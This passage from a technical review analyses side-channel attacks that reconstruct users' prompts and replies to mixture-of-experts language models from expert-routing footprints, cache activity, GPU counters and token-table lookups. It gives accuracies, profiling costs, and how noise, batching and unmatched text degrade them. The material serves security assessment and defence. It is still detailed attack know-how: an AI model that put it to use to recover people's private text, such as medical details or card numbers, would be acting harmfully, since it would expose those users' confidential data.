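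It nevertheless recovered 93.6% of the tokens in replies to a general set of prompts, 91.5% in answers to medical questions and 91.9% in answers to financial ones. The replies in each data set contained about 18,000 to 40,000 different tokens. Ding and colleagues trained on 90% of each data set's expert sequences and tested on the remaining 10%. They do not say whether they kept all the tokens from a reply on the same side of this split. If they didn't, the test was easier than an attack on a new reply would be.

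Many of the wrong guesses were close in meaning, such as "home" for "house", and Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the expert sequence carries semantic information. The reconstructions they print also contain worse errors, several of them in names and numbers. "Four Seasons Hotel" became "Sixhour Hotel", the year 1999 became 1989, and the Latin name of the house mouse became nonsense. A reader would still know what these replies were about, but a reconstruction with 92% of its tokens correct can be missing the one name or number the attacker wanted.

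### Why neighbouring tokens help

Nuriyev and Kulp compared two decoders for gpt-oss-20b on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They ran the model over 100 million tokens for training and 10 million for testing, in chunks of 32 tokens, and used the expert selections from all 24 layers.

The first decoder was a three-layer neural network that predicted each token from that token's expert selections alone. Its first guess was right 63.1% of the time, and the right token was among its first ten guesses 84.3% of the time. Accuracy declined when the network had more than six layers.

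The second decoder receives the selections for all 32 tokens at once. Its input for each token and layer is a list of 32 zeros and ones, one per expert, with ones marking the four selected experts. A small network processes each layer's list, and the decoder joins the results into one vector per token and adds the token's position. Several attention layers then let each position draw on all the others. A final step outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. This decoder's first guess was right 91.2% of the time, which reduces the expected errors in a 32-token chunk from about 12 to 3.

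In terms of information, the additional selections can only help. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $I_t$ is its set of expert selections, then

$$H(x_t \mid I_1, \dots, I_{32}) \le H(x_t \mid I_t),$$

where $H$ is the entropy that remains once the decoder has seen the selections. How much they help depends on how the tokens and their routing relate to one another.

Part of the benefit comes from the fact that some words are more likely than others to follow a given word. In an invented example, a token's expert selections are three times as likely for "bats" as for "rats", and the two words are equally common, so the first decoder would choose "bats". But "rats" follows "cotton" twenty times as often as "bats" does. If the neighbouring selections show that the previous word was "cotton", the odds become 20 to 3 in favour of "rats".

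The rest comes from the routing itself, which depends on the context as well as the token. Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on the word "apple" in an everyday passage and in one about programming. The two passages mostly shared experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) similarly reports that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones. Routing can reflect the context even when the token is always the same. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) examined the experts that a Qwen model used to produce the marker that ends its turn. The model had been solving one of ten problems, and the expert selections still clustered by problem, with less than 5% leakage between clusters.

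This influence of the context is noise to a decoder that processes one token at a time. A decoder that processes the whole chunk can estimate the context and correct for it, much as the second point of the trace exposed the noise in the first in the earlier two-candidate example. The routing of later tokens also depends partly on earlier ones, so it can help identify an ambiguous token a few positions back. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure how much of the improvement is due to language and how much to routing. The split matters for secrets such as passwords, because neighbouring words do little to predict a random string. The web text they used includes some of these secrets, but an average over all tokens doesn't show how well the decoder recovers them.

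A neural network reached only 63.1% on gpt-oss-20b, while logistic regression exceeded 91% on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, but the tasks were very different. The upper limit on what the routing can reveal per token is nearly twice as high for DeepSeek-V2 Lite. Ding and colleagues also reconstructed text that the model had written itself, within one kind of subject matter at a time, whereas Nuriyev and Kulp used web pages on every subject and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The two decoders for gpt-oss-20b used the same data, so the gap between 63.1% and 91.2% fairly measures how much the neighbouring tokens add. Nobody has made that comparison on DeepSeek-V2 Lite.

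Weiss and colleagues relied far more on context. A network identifying a token from one cache measurement was right less than 1% of the time. They instead sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate the sequence of group labels into text. On a laptop running Phi-3-mini, another language model judged 57.5% of the reconstructed opening segments equivalent in meaning to the originals. With Llama-3, which has a vocabulary four times as large, the figure was 39.7%.

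Such a decoder is dangerous because it writes fluent text whether or not the evidence supports it. One reconstruction passed as a success even though it replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome with "Cyanobacteria and fungi". It also changed the statement that the two illnesses share some symptoms, such as fatigue, into one that the bacteria and fungi "do not always and everywhere" share them.

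### Errors in the footprint

To simulate imperfect measurements, Nuriyev and Kulp replaced a fraction of the expert selections with randomly chosen experts. Accuracy fell as the fraction grew, but the decoder still recovered text. The footprint has a good deal of redundancy. A token in gpt-oss-20b has 96 selections across all the layers, so if 10% are wrong, about 86 are still correct.

Weiss and colleagues had only one group label per token, so each error hurt their results more. They trained the decoder only on unaltered sequences. When they then deleted, inserted or changed labels with a 15% probability per token, the share of opening segments judged equivalent fell from 57.5% to about 30%.

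Both tests assume that errors are random and independent. A real side channel might confuse the same two experts every time, or miss several tokens in a row when another program interrupts the measurement. Nuriyev and Kulp's test shows that their decoder does not need a perfect footprint, but not how accurate it would be with a particular side channel. An attacker who knows what errors to expect could add them to the profiling data, so the decoder learns to correct for them.

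### How many examples, and at what cost

More profiling data improved accuracy in every case. Ding and colleagues varied the number of templated prompts for DeepSeek-V2 Lite and TinyMixtral. Accuracy rose with the number of prompts for both models, but more steeply for TinyMixtral, because each of its footprints contains less information and the classifier needs more of them. TinyMixtral's 47.3% accuracy is therefore partly due to stopping at 8,000 prompts. An assessor who finds low accuracy with a small profile should enlarge it before concluding that the model leaks little. Nuriyev and Kulp's sequence decoder also lost accuracy gradually as they reduced the training text below 100 million tokens.

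The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Weiss and colleagues sent 250 special prompts that measured about 2,500 of the 32,000 tokens in Phi-3-mini's vocabulary, five times each. These were the most frequent tokens, which make up most of any text, and the result was within about three percentage points of that of an unlimited profile. Profiling with ordinary questions required a large number of them because less common tokens appear in them only occasionally.

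Profiling prompts takes little computing time. The attacker has to run only the prefill stage, which took 0.37 seconds per prompt on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, or about an hour for all 10,000 prompts. On TinyMixtral, the full set took less than seven minutes. Ding and colleagues ran their experiments on one workstation with a single graphics card.

Profiling replies took much longer, because the model had to generate every token in turn at 0.09 seconds each.

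| Data set | Tokens generated | Profiling time |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 2,978,872 | 75 hours |
| Medical questions | 2,561,922 | 64 hours |
| Financial questions | 2,158,464 | 54 hours |
| All three | 7,699,258 | 193 hours |

Ding and colleagues treat the time needed to train the classifier afterwards as negligible, which is accurate for logistic regression but not for every decoder. Weiss and colleagues took up to six hours to train one language model for the opening segment of a reply and four days to train another for the rest.

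The 193 hours could also be reduced. Generating the 100 million tokens that Nuriyev and Kulp used would have taken 2,500 hours at 0.09 seconds per token, or more than three months. They avoided this by giving the model existing text to read, which it processed 32 tokens at a time. Ding and colleagues report a prefill time of 0.37 seconds for a prompt of roughly 50 to 150 tokens, which is 12 to 36 times faster per token than decoding. At that rate, an attacker who already had suitable replies on file could record the expert selections for all 7.7 million tokens in 5 to 16 hours. In either case, the attacker builds the profile once for each model and can then use it against any number of people.

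## From a victim's measurements to footprints

To use the classifier on a victim, the attacker must first turn a noisy trace into an estimate of the expert load or the expert sequence. Ding and colleagues tested this step on a workstation that ran DeepSeek-V2 Lite on its AMD processor (CPU) or its NVIDIA A6000 graphics card (GPU). They built a separate side channel for each footprint on each chip.

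### What the four channels observe

| Footprint and chip | What the attacker observes | Access needed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert load, CPU | How long each expert runs, judged from activity in the processor's caches | A program on the same physical core | Correlation 0.901 |
| Expert load, GPU | How many threads each expert uses | Permission to read the GPU's performance counters | Correlation 0.993 |
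| Expert sequence, CPU | Which experts' memory the model has just used | A program on the same core that shares the model's memory | 99.2% of experts |
| Expert sequence, GPU | Which regions of GPU memory the model has just used | A program on the same GPU that shares the model's memory | 94.3% of experts |

On the CPU, the software runs a layer's experts one after another, so an expert with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long. Each matrix multiplication causes a burst of activity in one of the caches when it starts. Noise hides about 2% of these bursts, and measurements of a second cache help recover them. The GPU processes an expert's tokens in parallel, and the number of threads is proportional to the number of tokens.

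A correlation of 1 between the estimated and true loads means that they rise and fall exactly together. Correlation ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were double the true load, but a classifier trained on token counts would then receive the wrong numbers. An attacker who measures time therefore also has to work out how long one token takes.

A characteristic error of the GPU channel for the expert sequence is that an inactive expert can look active when its neighbours run. The channel uses a cache of recent address translations, in which each entry covers a 32-megabyte block of memory. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, each expert straddles two of these blocks and shares each block with a neighbour. The attacker counts an expert as active if the model has used both of its blocks. When experts 60 and 62 run, they together touch both of expert 61's blocks, so 61 looks active too. The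 outermost blocks also hold parts of the model that always run, so the first expert looks active whenever the second one is.

### How much accuracy survives

Ding and colleagues then gave the estimated footprints to the classifiers they had trained on exact ones.

| Task | Exact footprints | CPU traces | GPU traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness, short templates | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Reply tokens, general prompts | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

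(Their abstract gives 92.8% for replies as a result on both chips, but it is the CPU figure.)

For illnesses, the loss is about two more mistakes in 2,000 prompts. The CPU estimates were much worse than the GPU estimates, yet both led to the same accuracy. The test was evidently too easy to show how much measurement noise reduces accuracy. It used only short templated prompts, for which the exact footprints identify the illness almost every time.

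A simple calculation suggests that noise would reduce accuracy more on harder text. Suppose the estimated load has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true load among prompts about the same illness, and the measurement errors are independent. The noise then reduces the separation $\Delta$ between two illnesses to $\rho\Delta$. If $\Delta = 6$, a correlation of 0.9 raises the error rate of the best possible classifier from 0.13% to 0.35%. If $\Delta = 2$, it raises the error rate from 15.9% to 18.4%, an increase more than ten times as large in percentage points. Illness accuracy on short unstructured text was only 56.5% with exact footprints, and Ding and colleagues did not repeat that test with traces.

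The published correlation may also overstate how much the channel reveals. If it was calculated across all the experts together, part of it comes from some experts being used more than others in every prompt. An attacker needs the differences between prompts, which are smaller, so noise can hide them more easily.

### Nine wrong experts per token

For replies, the arithmetic is more direct. DeepSeek-V2 Lite makes 156 expert selections per token. If the channel identifies a share $q$ of them correctly, the expected number of errors per token is

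$$156\,(1-q),$$

which is 1.2 for the CPU channel and 8.9 for the GPU channel. If the errors are also independent and equally likely for every selection, the chance that a token's footprint contains no error at all is $q^{156}$. This is 29% on the CPU and about 0.01% on the GPU. Hardly any token produced a perfect footprint on the GPU, but the classifier still recovered 82.5% of them.

This is possible because logistic regression adds up one weight for each active expert, so the right token's lead over the next-highest-scoring token is the sum of many small contributions. Nine wrong selections out of 156 remove about 6% of that lead on average, and the weights of the wrongly included experts add some noise. The classifier still identifies most tokens correctly because their lead is large enough, but it gets the nearly tied ones wrong.

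The assumption that errors spread evenly is doubtful for the GPU channel. Its errors fall on the neighbours of active experts, adding experts instead of removing them. The same token tends to activate the same experts, so its footprint will tend to contain the same errors. Some tokens may have almost perfect footprints while others have wrong ones every time. Nuriyev and Kulp's corruption test, which inserted experts at random, does not reproduce this pattern. Ding and colleagues put the error from shared blocks at 3.4%. If that figure uses the same measure as the 94.3%, other causes account for the remaining 2.3 percentage points.

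Regular mistakes follow from the true footprint by a known rule, so an attacker could train a classifier to allow for them. The 82.5% comes from a classifier trained only on exact footprints, so it is not an upper limit for this channel.

The loss of accuracy matters most for exact details such as addresses and account numbers. If token errors are independent, the chance of recovering ten tokens in a row is 52% with exact footprints, 47% with CPU traces and 15% with GPU traces.

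### Other users on the same machine

Those results come from a machine that ran only the victim, the attacker and the operating system's background processes. Ding and colleagues then added other users who ran the same model at the same time. The errors per token below follow from the formula above.

| Other workloads | CPU, experts correct | Errors per token | GPU, experts correct | Errors per token |
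|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 1.2 | 94.3% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 91.2% | 13.7 | 85.1% | 23.2 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 25.3 | 78.5% | 33.5 |
| 3 | 81.4% | 29.0 | 68.3% | 49.5 |
| 4 | 81.8% | 28.4 | 68.4% | 49.3 |

The measurements stop at three workloads because the hardware could not run more at once. Even 68.4% is far above the 9.4% expected from picking 6 of 64 experts at random. But a single other user is enough to push the CPU channel's accuracy below the level at which the GPU channel recovered 82.5% of tokens. The test measured only expert identification, so the accuracy of whole replies under these conditions is unknown. The headline figure of 92.8% applies to an otherwise idle machine.

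Ding and colleagues argue that other users do not disturb the two channels for the expert load, because the caches involved belong to a single core and the GPU's counters label each piece of work with the process it came from. They give no measurements to support this.

The victim is unlikely to notice the spying. The cache measurements added 1.2% to the model's computation time, the CPU and GPU channels that track the expert sequence added 4.4% and 5.0%, and the performance counters added 7.9%. At 0.09 seconds per reply token, a 5% delay adds less than 0.005 seconds to each token.

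### Is the access realistic?

The attacker's program has to run on the same physical core as the model. Many processors let two programs run on one core at the same time and share its caches. Weiss and colleagues, whose attack also needs this feature, note that it is usually switched on in consumer machines and cite a 25% to 35% loss of performance when it is switched off. Malware on a personal computer could therefore share a core with the model without special privileges. A cloud customer who has whole cores to themselves is not exposed in this way. The cache channel also works best if the model runs on a single core, because it relies on the experts running one after another there.

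**Shared memory.** Ding and colleagues describe this as sharing a common software library, which is ordinary. But the attacker watches the memory that holds the experts, and sharing a program's code does not necessarily mean sharing a model's weights. Weiss and colleagues therefore class the CPU version of the attack as dependent on a non-standard shared resource. Such sharing is more common on personal computers than "non-standard" would imply. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that popular programs for running models locally map the model file straight into memory, and another program that can read the file can then share that memory.

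**Performance counters.** Access to these counters is the assumption that an assessor can check most easily. Ding and colleagues write that NVIDIA's profiling tool Nsight works without administrator rights. However, according to NVIDIA's support page, recent drivers disable the GPU's performance counters for regular users, a change made in response to earlier research on side channels. This was still the default in March 2026, according to Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a help page from the cloud provider Crusoe that also explains how to lift the restriction. NVIDIA specifies that restricted users cannot profile anything with Nsight Compute, one of its tools. Ordinary users therefore cannot use the most accurate channel for the expert load unless an administrator has enabled the counters, which developers sometimes need for tuning software.

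Closing the counters does not remove the differences in execution, and other researchers have found further ways to observe them. *GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) examines a matrix accelerator that Intel builds into the cores of recent server processors. The accelerator powers down in stages when idle and needs up to 20,000 clock cycles to wake up. An attacker on the same core can time their own use of it to learn how recently the victim used it. In a test on a mixture-of-experts model, this revealed the expert choice with 100% accuracy. (The abstract also mentions a precision of 0.89, which cannot describe the same test, since 100% accuracy implies a precision of 1.) The channel reveals how much the accelerator worked, so the attack works only if experts differ in size or tokens use different numbers of experts. The 100% result therefore doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V2 Lite,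 where every token uses six experts of equal size. The delays also revealed whether an input had been in a model's training data, with 81% accuracy for a transformer that stops early when its confidence is high.

Cloud providers can also divide one GPU into partitions for different customers. *Behind Bars* (2026) demonstrates a timing leak between such partitions on NVIDIA hardware. An attacker in one partition can infer when the victim's software in another starts new pieces of work on the GPU, including during language-model inference. This timing information is less detailed than an expert load, but the leak means that partitions do not fully isolate customers from each other.

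### Batching and many GPUs

Ding and colleagues leave models spread over several GPUs to future work, and even in their tests with competing workloads, they ran the other users as separate processes. Large services usually process requests from many users together in a batch, so an observer sees the work for the whole batch. No one has published a test of these channels under batching, but some arithmetic shows how much batching could change the results.

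Consider one decoding step in which each of $B$ users receives one new token. If every token picked 6 of 64 experts at random, the expected number of experts that run in a layer would be

$$64\left(1-\left(\tfrac{58}{64}\right)^{B}\right).$$

This is 6 for a single user, about 35 for 8 users, and about 61 for 32 users. Real routing is not random, so the actual numbers would be somewhat lower. Still, with 32 users, a channel that shows only whether an expert ran would show nearly all of them running for nearly every token, which makes it almost useless for reconstructing one person's reply.

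The expert load degrades more gradually. In the rough model from the previous section, an expert separates two secrets by $\delta = ma/\sqrt{Nv}$ standard deviations, where $N$ is the number of tokens that vary from prompt to prompt. Other users' tokens in the batch increase $N$ without adding information about the victim. For a 50-token prompt in a batch of 5,000 tokens, $\delta$ would fall by a factor of about 10. If the same factor applies to the full separation $\Delta$, the error rate for distinguishing two illnesses with $\Delta = 6$ would rise from 0.13% to 38%, close to guessing. An attacker who knew what the other users had typed could subtract their contribution, so someone who sends many of the requests in a batch has an advantage over a passive observer.

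Spreading the model over several GPUs limits what an attacker can measure from any one of them. If eight GPUs held equal shares of DeepSeek-V2 Lite's experts, an attacker on one GPU would see 208 of the 1,664 load values. That could still be enough for templated prompts, since the attack identified the illness 47.3% of the time from TinyMixtral's 48 values. The GPUs also have to send tokens to one another, and Ding and colleagues expect the timing and size of these transfers to form another side channel.

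These calculations apply to an outsider who sees only totals. They don't imply any protection against a server's operator, who can record each token's routing separately.

### Attacks that read the tokens directly

An attacker who can see which token the model is processing doesn't need to infer it from the experts. Gao and colleagues used the processor's cache to observe the model looking up token vectors in a table before the first layer. The model file's public layout shows which row of the table belongs to which token, so the attack needs neither a profile of the victim's machine nor user access to the victim's model. It also works on dense models.

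Replies are easier to reconstruct because the model looks up their tokens one at a time at regular intervals, which reveals the order and helps to separate real lookups from noise. The attackers trained a language model to clean up the result, using public text with artificial errors added. Across five models, the reconstructed replies were on average 94.8% similar to the originals, measured by how many characters one would have to change. Without the clean-up model, the similarity fell by only about 10 percentage points, so most of the text came from the trace.

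The lookups for a prompt happen almost simultaneously, so the attacker gets a jumbled set of words. A second language model put them in order, using the reconstructed reply as a guide, and the results had an average similarity of 82.7% to the originals. Long prompts were much less accurate, with character similarity falling to about a third on one collection with prompts of around 200 tokens.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless report that 99.9% of prompts leaked. They count a reconstruction as successful if its similarity in meaning to the original, measured automatically, passes a threshold based on the judgements of 100 volunteers. In a control test, they reconstructed prompts from the replies alone, without any trace of the prompt, and the success rate was still 95.8%, compared with 99.7% with the trace. Adding the trace raised character similarity more, from 55.2% to 76.2%. The side channel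 therefore mainly helped recover the wording, because the topic was mostly clear from the reply.

The attack requires the table lookup to run on the CPU. It succeeded on all ten programs tested when the whole model ran on the CPU, and on nine of the ten with a GPU. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers library, performs the lookup on the GPU. Weiss and colleagues consider the CPU requirement a serious restriction and write that the lookup stays on the GPU whenever the whole model fits there. But Gao and colleagues used each program's default settings, so their nine successes are evidence that the lookup often ran on the CPU in early 2025.

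A malicious cloud provider can go further, even against a model inside a confidential virtual machine, which encrypts its memory to keep the provider out. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such an attack. The provider still manages the encrypted memory and shares the processor's caches with the virtual machine, so it can observe which memory locations the machine uses. The attack targets the step that splits a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of the text in a table. This step normally runs on the CPU even if the model runs on a GPU, and the attacker needs to know only the model's vocabulary.

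The attacker needs no trained classifier but must first locate the table's entries in memory by sending their own prompts. This took about six hours, and the locations stay valid until the program restarts. The attacker then needed to observe each prompt only once. Hornetz and colleagues recovered 287 of 500 questions without error on Llama 3.2 and 316 on Gemma 3, with average similarities of 91.5% and 94.2%. They used a general-purpose language model to extract the prompt from the raw output.

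They also tested 500 invented personal profiles, this time without a language model's help. The attack recovered complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases on Llama 3.2 and 93.6% on Gemma 3, and social security numbers in 90.8% and 99.8% respectively. Card and social security numbers are the hardest targets for attacks that rely on neighbouring words. The victim program was simple and ran alone on a single-core virtual machine, so a busy service might be harder to attack. AMD (2026), in a notice also titled *TDXRay*, classes these techniques as known behaviour outside the threat model for its own confidential machines. AMD leaves it to developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

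The more coarsely an attacker observes memory, the more they need a profile. Gao and colleagues could tell individual table rows apart. Weiss and colleagues watched the step that turns reply tokens back into text, but through a cache with only 64 distinguishable positions. Phi-3-mini has 32,000 tokens, so each position corresponds to an average of 500. A perfect reading of one position gives at most 6 of the 15 bits needed to identify a token, and the rest must be inferred from context using the language model. However, this attack depends less on the victim's set-up, since it requires only shared program code, which operating systems provide by default.

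The attack's accuracy depended heavily on test conditions. In the main experiments, Weiss and colleagues measured the cache activity of each token separately and matched these measurements to existing texts. They recovered the meaning of 61.6% of opening segments on a desktop computer with Phi-3-mini. They then ran the whole attack, including the profiling, on a live installation of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, with the same model. The success rate fell to 30.1%, which they attribute to irregular timing and imperfect alignment between the measurements and the tokens.

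## When the victim's text differs from the profiling text

Most of the accuracies so far come from tests that took the profiling text and the victim's text from the same source. An attacker who targets a real person has to guess what kind of text that person will write, and a profile that works well on one kind of text can fail on another.

### How the surrounding words shift the load

The expert load is a sum over tokens, so it splits into a part from the secret words and a part from the words around them. If $K$ is the set of positions that hold the secret, the load on expert $i$ is

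$$L_i = \sum_{t \in K} S_{i,t} + \sum_{t \notin K} S_{i,t}.$$

In a fixed template the surrounding words stay the same, so the second sum is nearly constant and the classifier can ignore it. A new template changes that constant.

In an invented example, a layer has four experts, and each token uses two of them. The attacker wants to distinguish asthma from diabetes. The two tokens of "asthma" both go to experts 1 and 3, and the two tokens of "diabetes" both go to experts 2 and 4. Templates P, Q and R each have 20 tokens besides the name of the illness.

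| Template | Surrounding words | With asthma | With diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (16, 12, 8, 4) | (18, 12, 10, 4) | (16, 14, 8, 6) |
| Q | (13, 15, 7, 5) | (15, 15, 9, 5) | (13, 17, 7, 7) |
| R | (19, 15, 5, 1) | (21, 15, 7, 1) | (19, 17, 5, 3) |

The attacker profiles only template P and matches each new load to the illness whose profiled load is nearest. A victim who mentions asthma in template Q produces the load (15, 15, 9, 5). Its squared distance is 20 from the profiled load for asthma but only 4 from the one for diabetes, so the attacker wrongly infers diabetes. Template R moves the load further than Q does but causes no error. For asthma in template R, the squared distance is 36 from the profiled load for asthma and 52 from the one for diabetes, so the attacker still infers asthma.

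The direction of the shift explains the difference. Let $d$ be the load for asthma minus the load for diabetes, which is $(2, -2, 2, -2)$ here, and let $s$ be the change in the surrounding load. The classifier mistakes asthma for diabetes when

$$s \cdot d < -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side is −8. The left-hand side is −16 for template Q and 0 for template R. A secret that affects the load strongly has a large $d$ and can withstand larger shifts. A real model also has many more load values (1,664 in DeepSeek-V2 Lite), and a shift unrelated to the secret will mostly point in directions that don't matter.

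An attacker who profiles both P and Q can do better, because the classifier can learn which differences come from the template. The quantity $3(L_3 - L_4) - (L_1 - L_2)$ is 12 for asthma and 4 for diabetes in both templates, and also in template R, which the attacker never profiled.

### Context also changes how the secret is routed

In the example, "asthma" always used the same experts, but in a real model the preceding text also affects the routing. Suppose in template Q the second token of "asthma" goes to experts 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 3. The load becomes (15, 15, 8, 6), and the quantity above falls from 12 to 6, which is closer to the value for diabetes. To allow for such changes, an attacker has to profile the secret words in many contexts.

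Researchers have disagreed about how large this effect is. *OpenMoE* (2024) reported that routing was largely independent of context. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) found that context does matter, but markedly less in a model's decoder layers, which generate text. Wang and colleagues dispute the *OpenMoE* finding and attribute it to insufficient training. In addition to testing the word "apple", they placed the same six-token sentence in an everyday passage and a medical one, and gpt-oss-20b again used different experts for the same tokens in its later layers.

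The broadest evidence comes from *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,000 pairs of sentences containing the same word, with either the same meaning or a different one. DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models all used fewer of the same experts for both sentences when the word's meaning differed. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and grew with model size.

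*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a larger difference, an 86% divergence between the experts for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank". This figure comes from a single pair of phrases and applies to the first two routing steps examined. At the third step, the two uses of "bank" shared a third of their experts.

Some side channels avoid this problem when identifying individual tokens. In the cache attack by Weiss and colleagues, the software reads the same table entry every time the model generates a given token, whatever the context. The attacker therefore needs to measure as many different tokens as possible, but doesn't need to measure each one in many contexts. However, a language model then turns the measurements into sentences, and it may do worse on subjects that its sample text didn't cover.

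### Three situations that need separate tests

The victim's text can relate to the profile in three ways, and a test of one says little about the others.

| Situation | What is new to the classifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Varied but matched text | Only the particular prompt | Free text from the same source as the profile |
| Changed context | The words around the secret | A new template or subject |
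| Unprofiled secret | The secret itself | An illness missing from the classifier's list |

When the profiling text varies in the same way as the victim's text, the surrounding words act as noise, but the classifier has already learned how large that noise is. Ding and colleagues identified 56.5% of illnesses under these conditions, using short unstructured prompts. They had profiled unstructured text as well, so the profile matched and the illness was simply harder to pick out. They nevertheless discuss this result together with their tests on new templates, as if both showed the effect of a mismatched profile. Accuracy for illness was 95.4% on a template missing from the profile, so varied wording reduced accuracy far more than a change of template did.

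Nuriyev and Kulp also used text from the same source to train and test their decoder, which recovered 91.2% of tokens from web pages. Their collection covers many subjects, which should help with a new one, but they didn't test the decoder on text from another source. They also split the text into chunks of 32 tokens, so the model's routing for each token reflected at most 31 earlier ones. In a real conversation, hundreds or thousands of tokens may precede the one the attacker wants. Nuriyev and Kulp list long sequences among the open questions.

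An unprofiled secret defeats an ordinary classifier completely. If gout is not among the 116 illnesses, the classifier will name another illness every time.

### A bound on the loss of accuracy

Machine-learning theory has a general result about classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training data the source and the new data the target. For a profiling attack, the source is the profiling text and the target is the victim's text. If $h$ is the attacker's classifier and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are its error rates on the two, then

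$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is what a matched test measures. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ describes how differently the two kinds of text look to classifiers of the attacker's type. To compute it, take two such classifiers and compare how often they disagree on the profiling text with how often they disagree on the victim's text. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the one classifier $h^*$ that does best on both kinds of text together:

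$$\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*).$$

The proof takes three steps. Whenever $h$ is wrong on the victim's text, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on that text. By the definition of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, this rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the profiling text by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. Whenever they disagree on the profiling text, at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

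A fourth template in the asthma example illustrates a large $\lambda$. If its surrounding words have the load (14, 14, 6, 6), a prompt about asthma produces (16, 14, 8, 6), exactly the load of diabetes in template P. Any classifier that gets this load right in one template gets it wrong in the other. With both illnesses equally common, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and no amount of profiling with template P will help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states more generally that a large $\lambda$ could still prevent a classifier from carrying over even if the divergence were zero.

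An assessor can estimate the divergence without knowing any of the victims' secrets. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If it errs at a rate $e$ on equal numbers of each, the estimate is

$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2e),$$

which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. This estimate is a lower bound on the divergence in the theorem, so a small value is encouraging for an attacker but guarantees nothing.

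The bound is more useful for ranking situations than for predicting accuracy. Ben-David and colleagues proved it for two classes, whereas an attacker may have to distinguish 116 illnesses. It also gives only the worst case. A classifier could probably separate the loads of two fixed templates almost perfectly, which would make the divergence close to 2 and could push the bound above 100% error. In an experiment on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on one type of product and tested them on clothing. The numerical bounds were too loose to be informative, but training on products more distant from clothing led to more errors.

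### Results for a new template

Ding and colleagues tested how well prompt inference works when the victim uses a template that is missing from the profile.

| Model | Attribute | Short templates, matched | Long templates, matched | New template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 Lite | Age | 98.9% | 85.5% | 83.9% |
| | Gender | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| | Blood type | 99.8% | 96.1% | 72.3% |
| | Illness | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
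| Qwen1.5-MoE | Age | 98.9% | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| | Gender | 99.9% | 93.3% | 98.7% |
| | Blood type | 99.8% | 98.0% | 76.7% |
| | Illness | 100% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| TinyMixtral | Age | 48.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| | Gender | 96.4% | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| | Blood type | 58.3% | 46.7% | 29.5% |
| | Illness | 47.3% | 53.8% | 16.6% |

The size of the loss depends on whether the new template is compared with short or long templates. For age on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the loss is 15 percentage points compared with short templates but less than 2 compared with long ones. On Qwen1.5-MoE, three of the four attributes were easier to infer from the new template than from matched long templates. Ding and colleagues don't state whether the new template was short or long, or how many templates the profile covered.

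Blood type is the exception on both larger models. Its accuracy fell by more than 20 points whichever comparison one uses, while illness stayed above 95%. Ding and colleagues don't explain this, but the additive account offers a possible reason. A blood type is only a letter or two and a sign, and A+ differs from A− by a single character. The difference $d$ between two blood types is therefore small, and a modest shift in the surrounding load can exceed it. Illness names often take several distinctive tokens, and they can also affect the routing of the words that follow.

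For TinyMixtral, accuracy fell on every attribute. Gender accuracy dropped from about 95% to 53.6%, just above the 50% expected by chance, while illness accuracy was still 19 times the chance level. TinyMixtral has only 48 load values, so a shift in them is more likely to point in a direction that the classifier uses.

The new template was similar to the others. All 20 templates that Ding and colleagues list request medical advice for one patient and contain the same six facts, mostly in a similar order. Two sentences that a person types about a worrying symptom would differ much more from the templates. Ding and colleagues could have tested this by profiling on templates and attacking their unstructured prompts, but they report no such result. The 95.4% figure applies to users who fill in a form that the attacker has nearly guessed, such as a hospital's standard intake text.

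### Results for a new subject in replies

For replies, Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on each of their three data sets and tested each classifier on all three. They also trained another on the three sets combined.

| Profile made from | General replies | Medical replies | Financial replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data | 93.6% | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| Medical data | 67.8% | 91.5% | 73.4% |
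| Financial data | 72.2% | 76.0% | 91.9% |
| All three | 92.6% | 91.7% | 91.4% |

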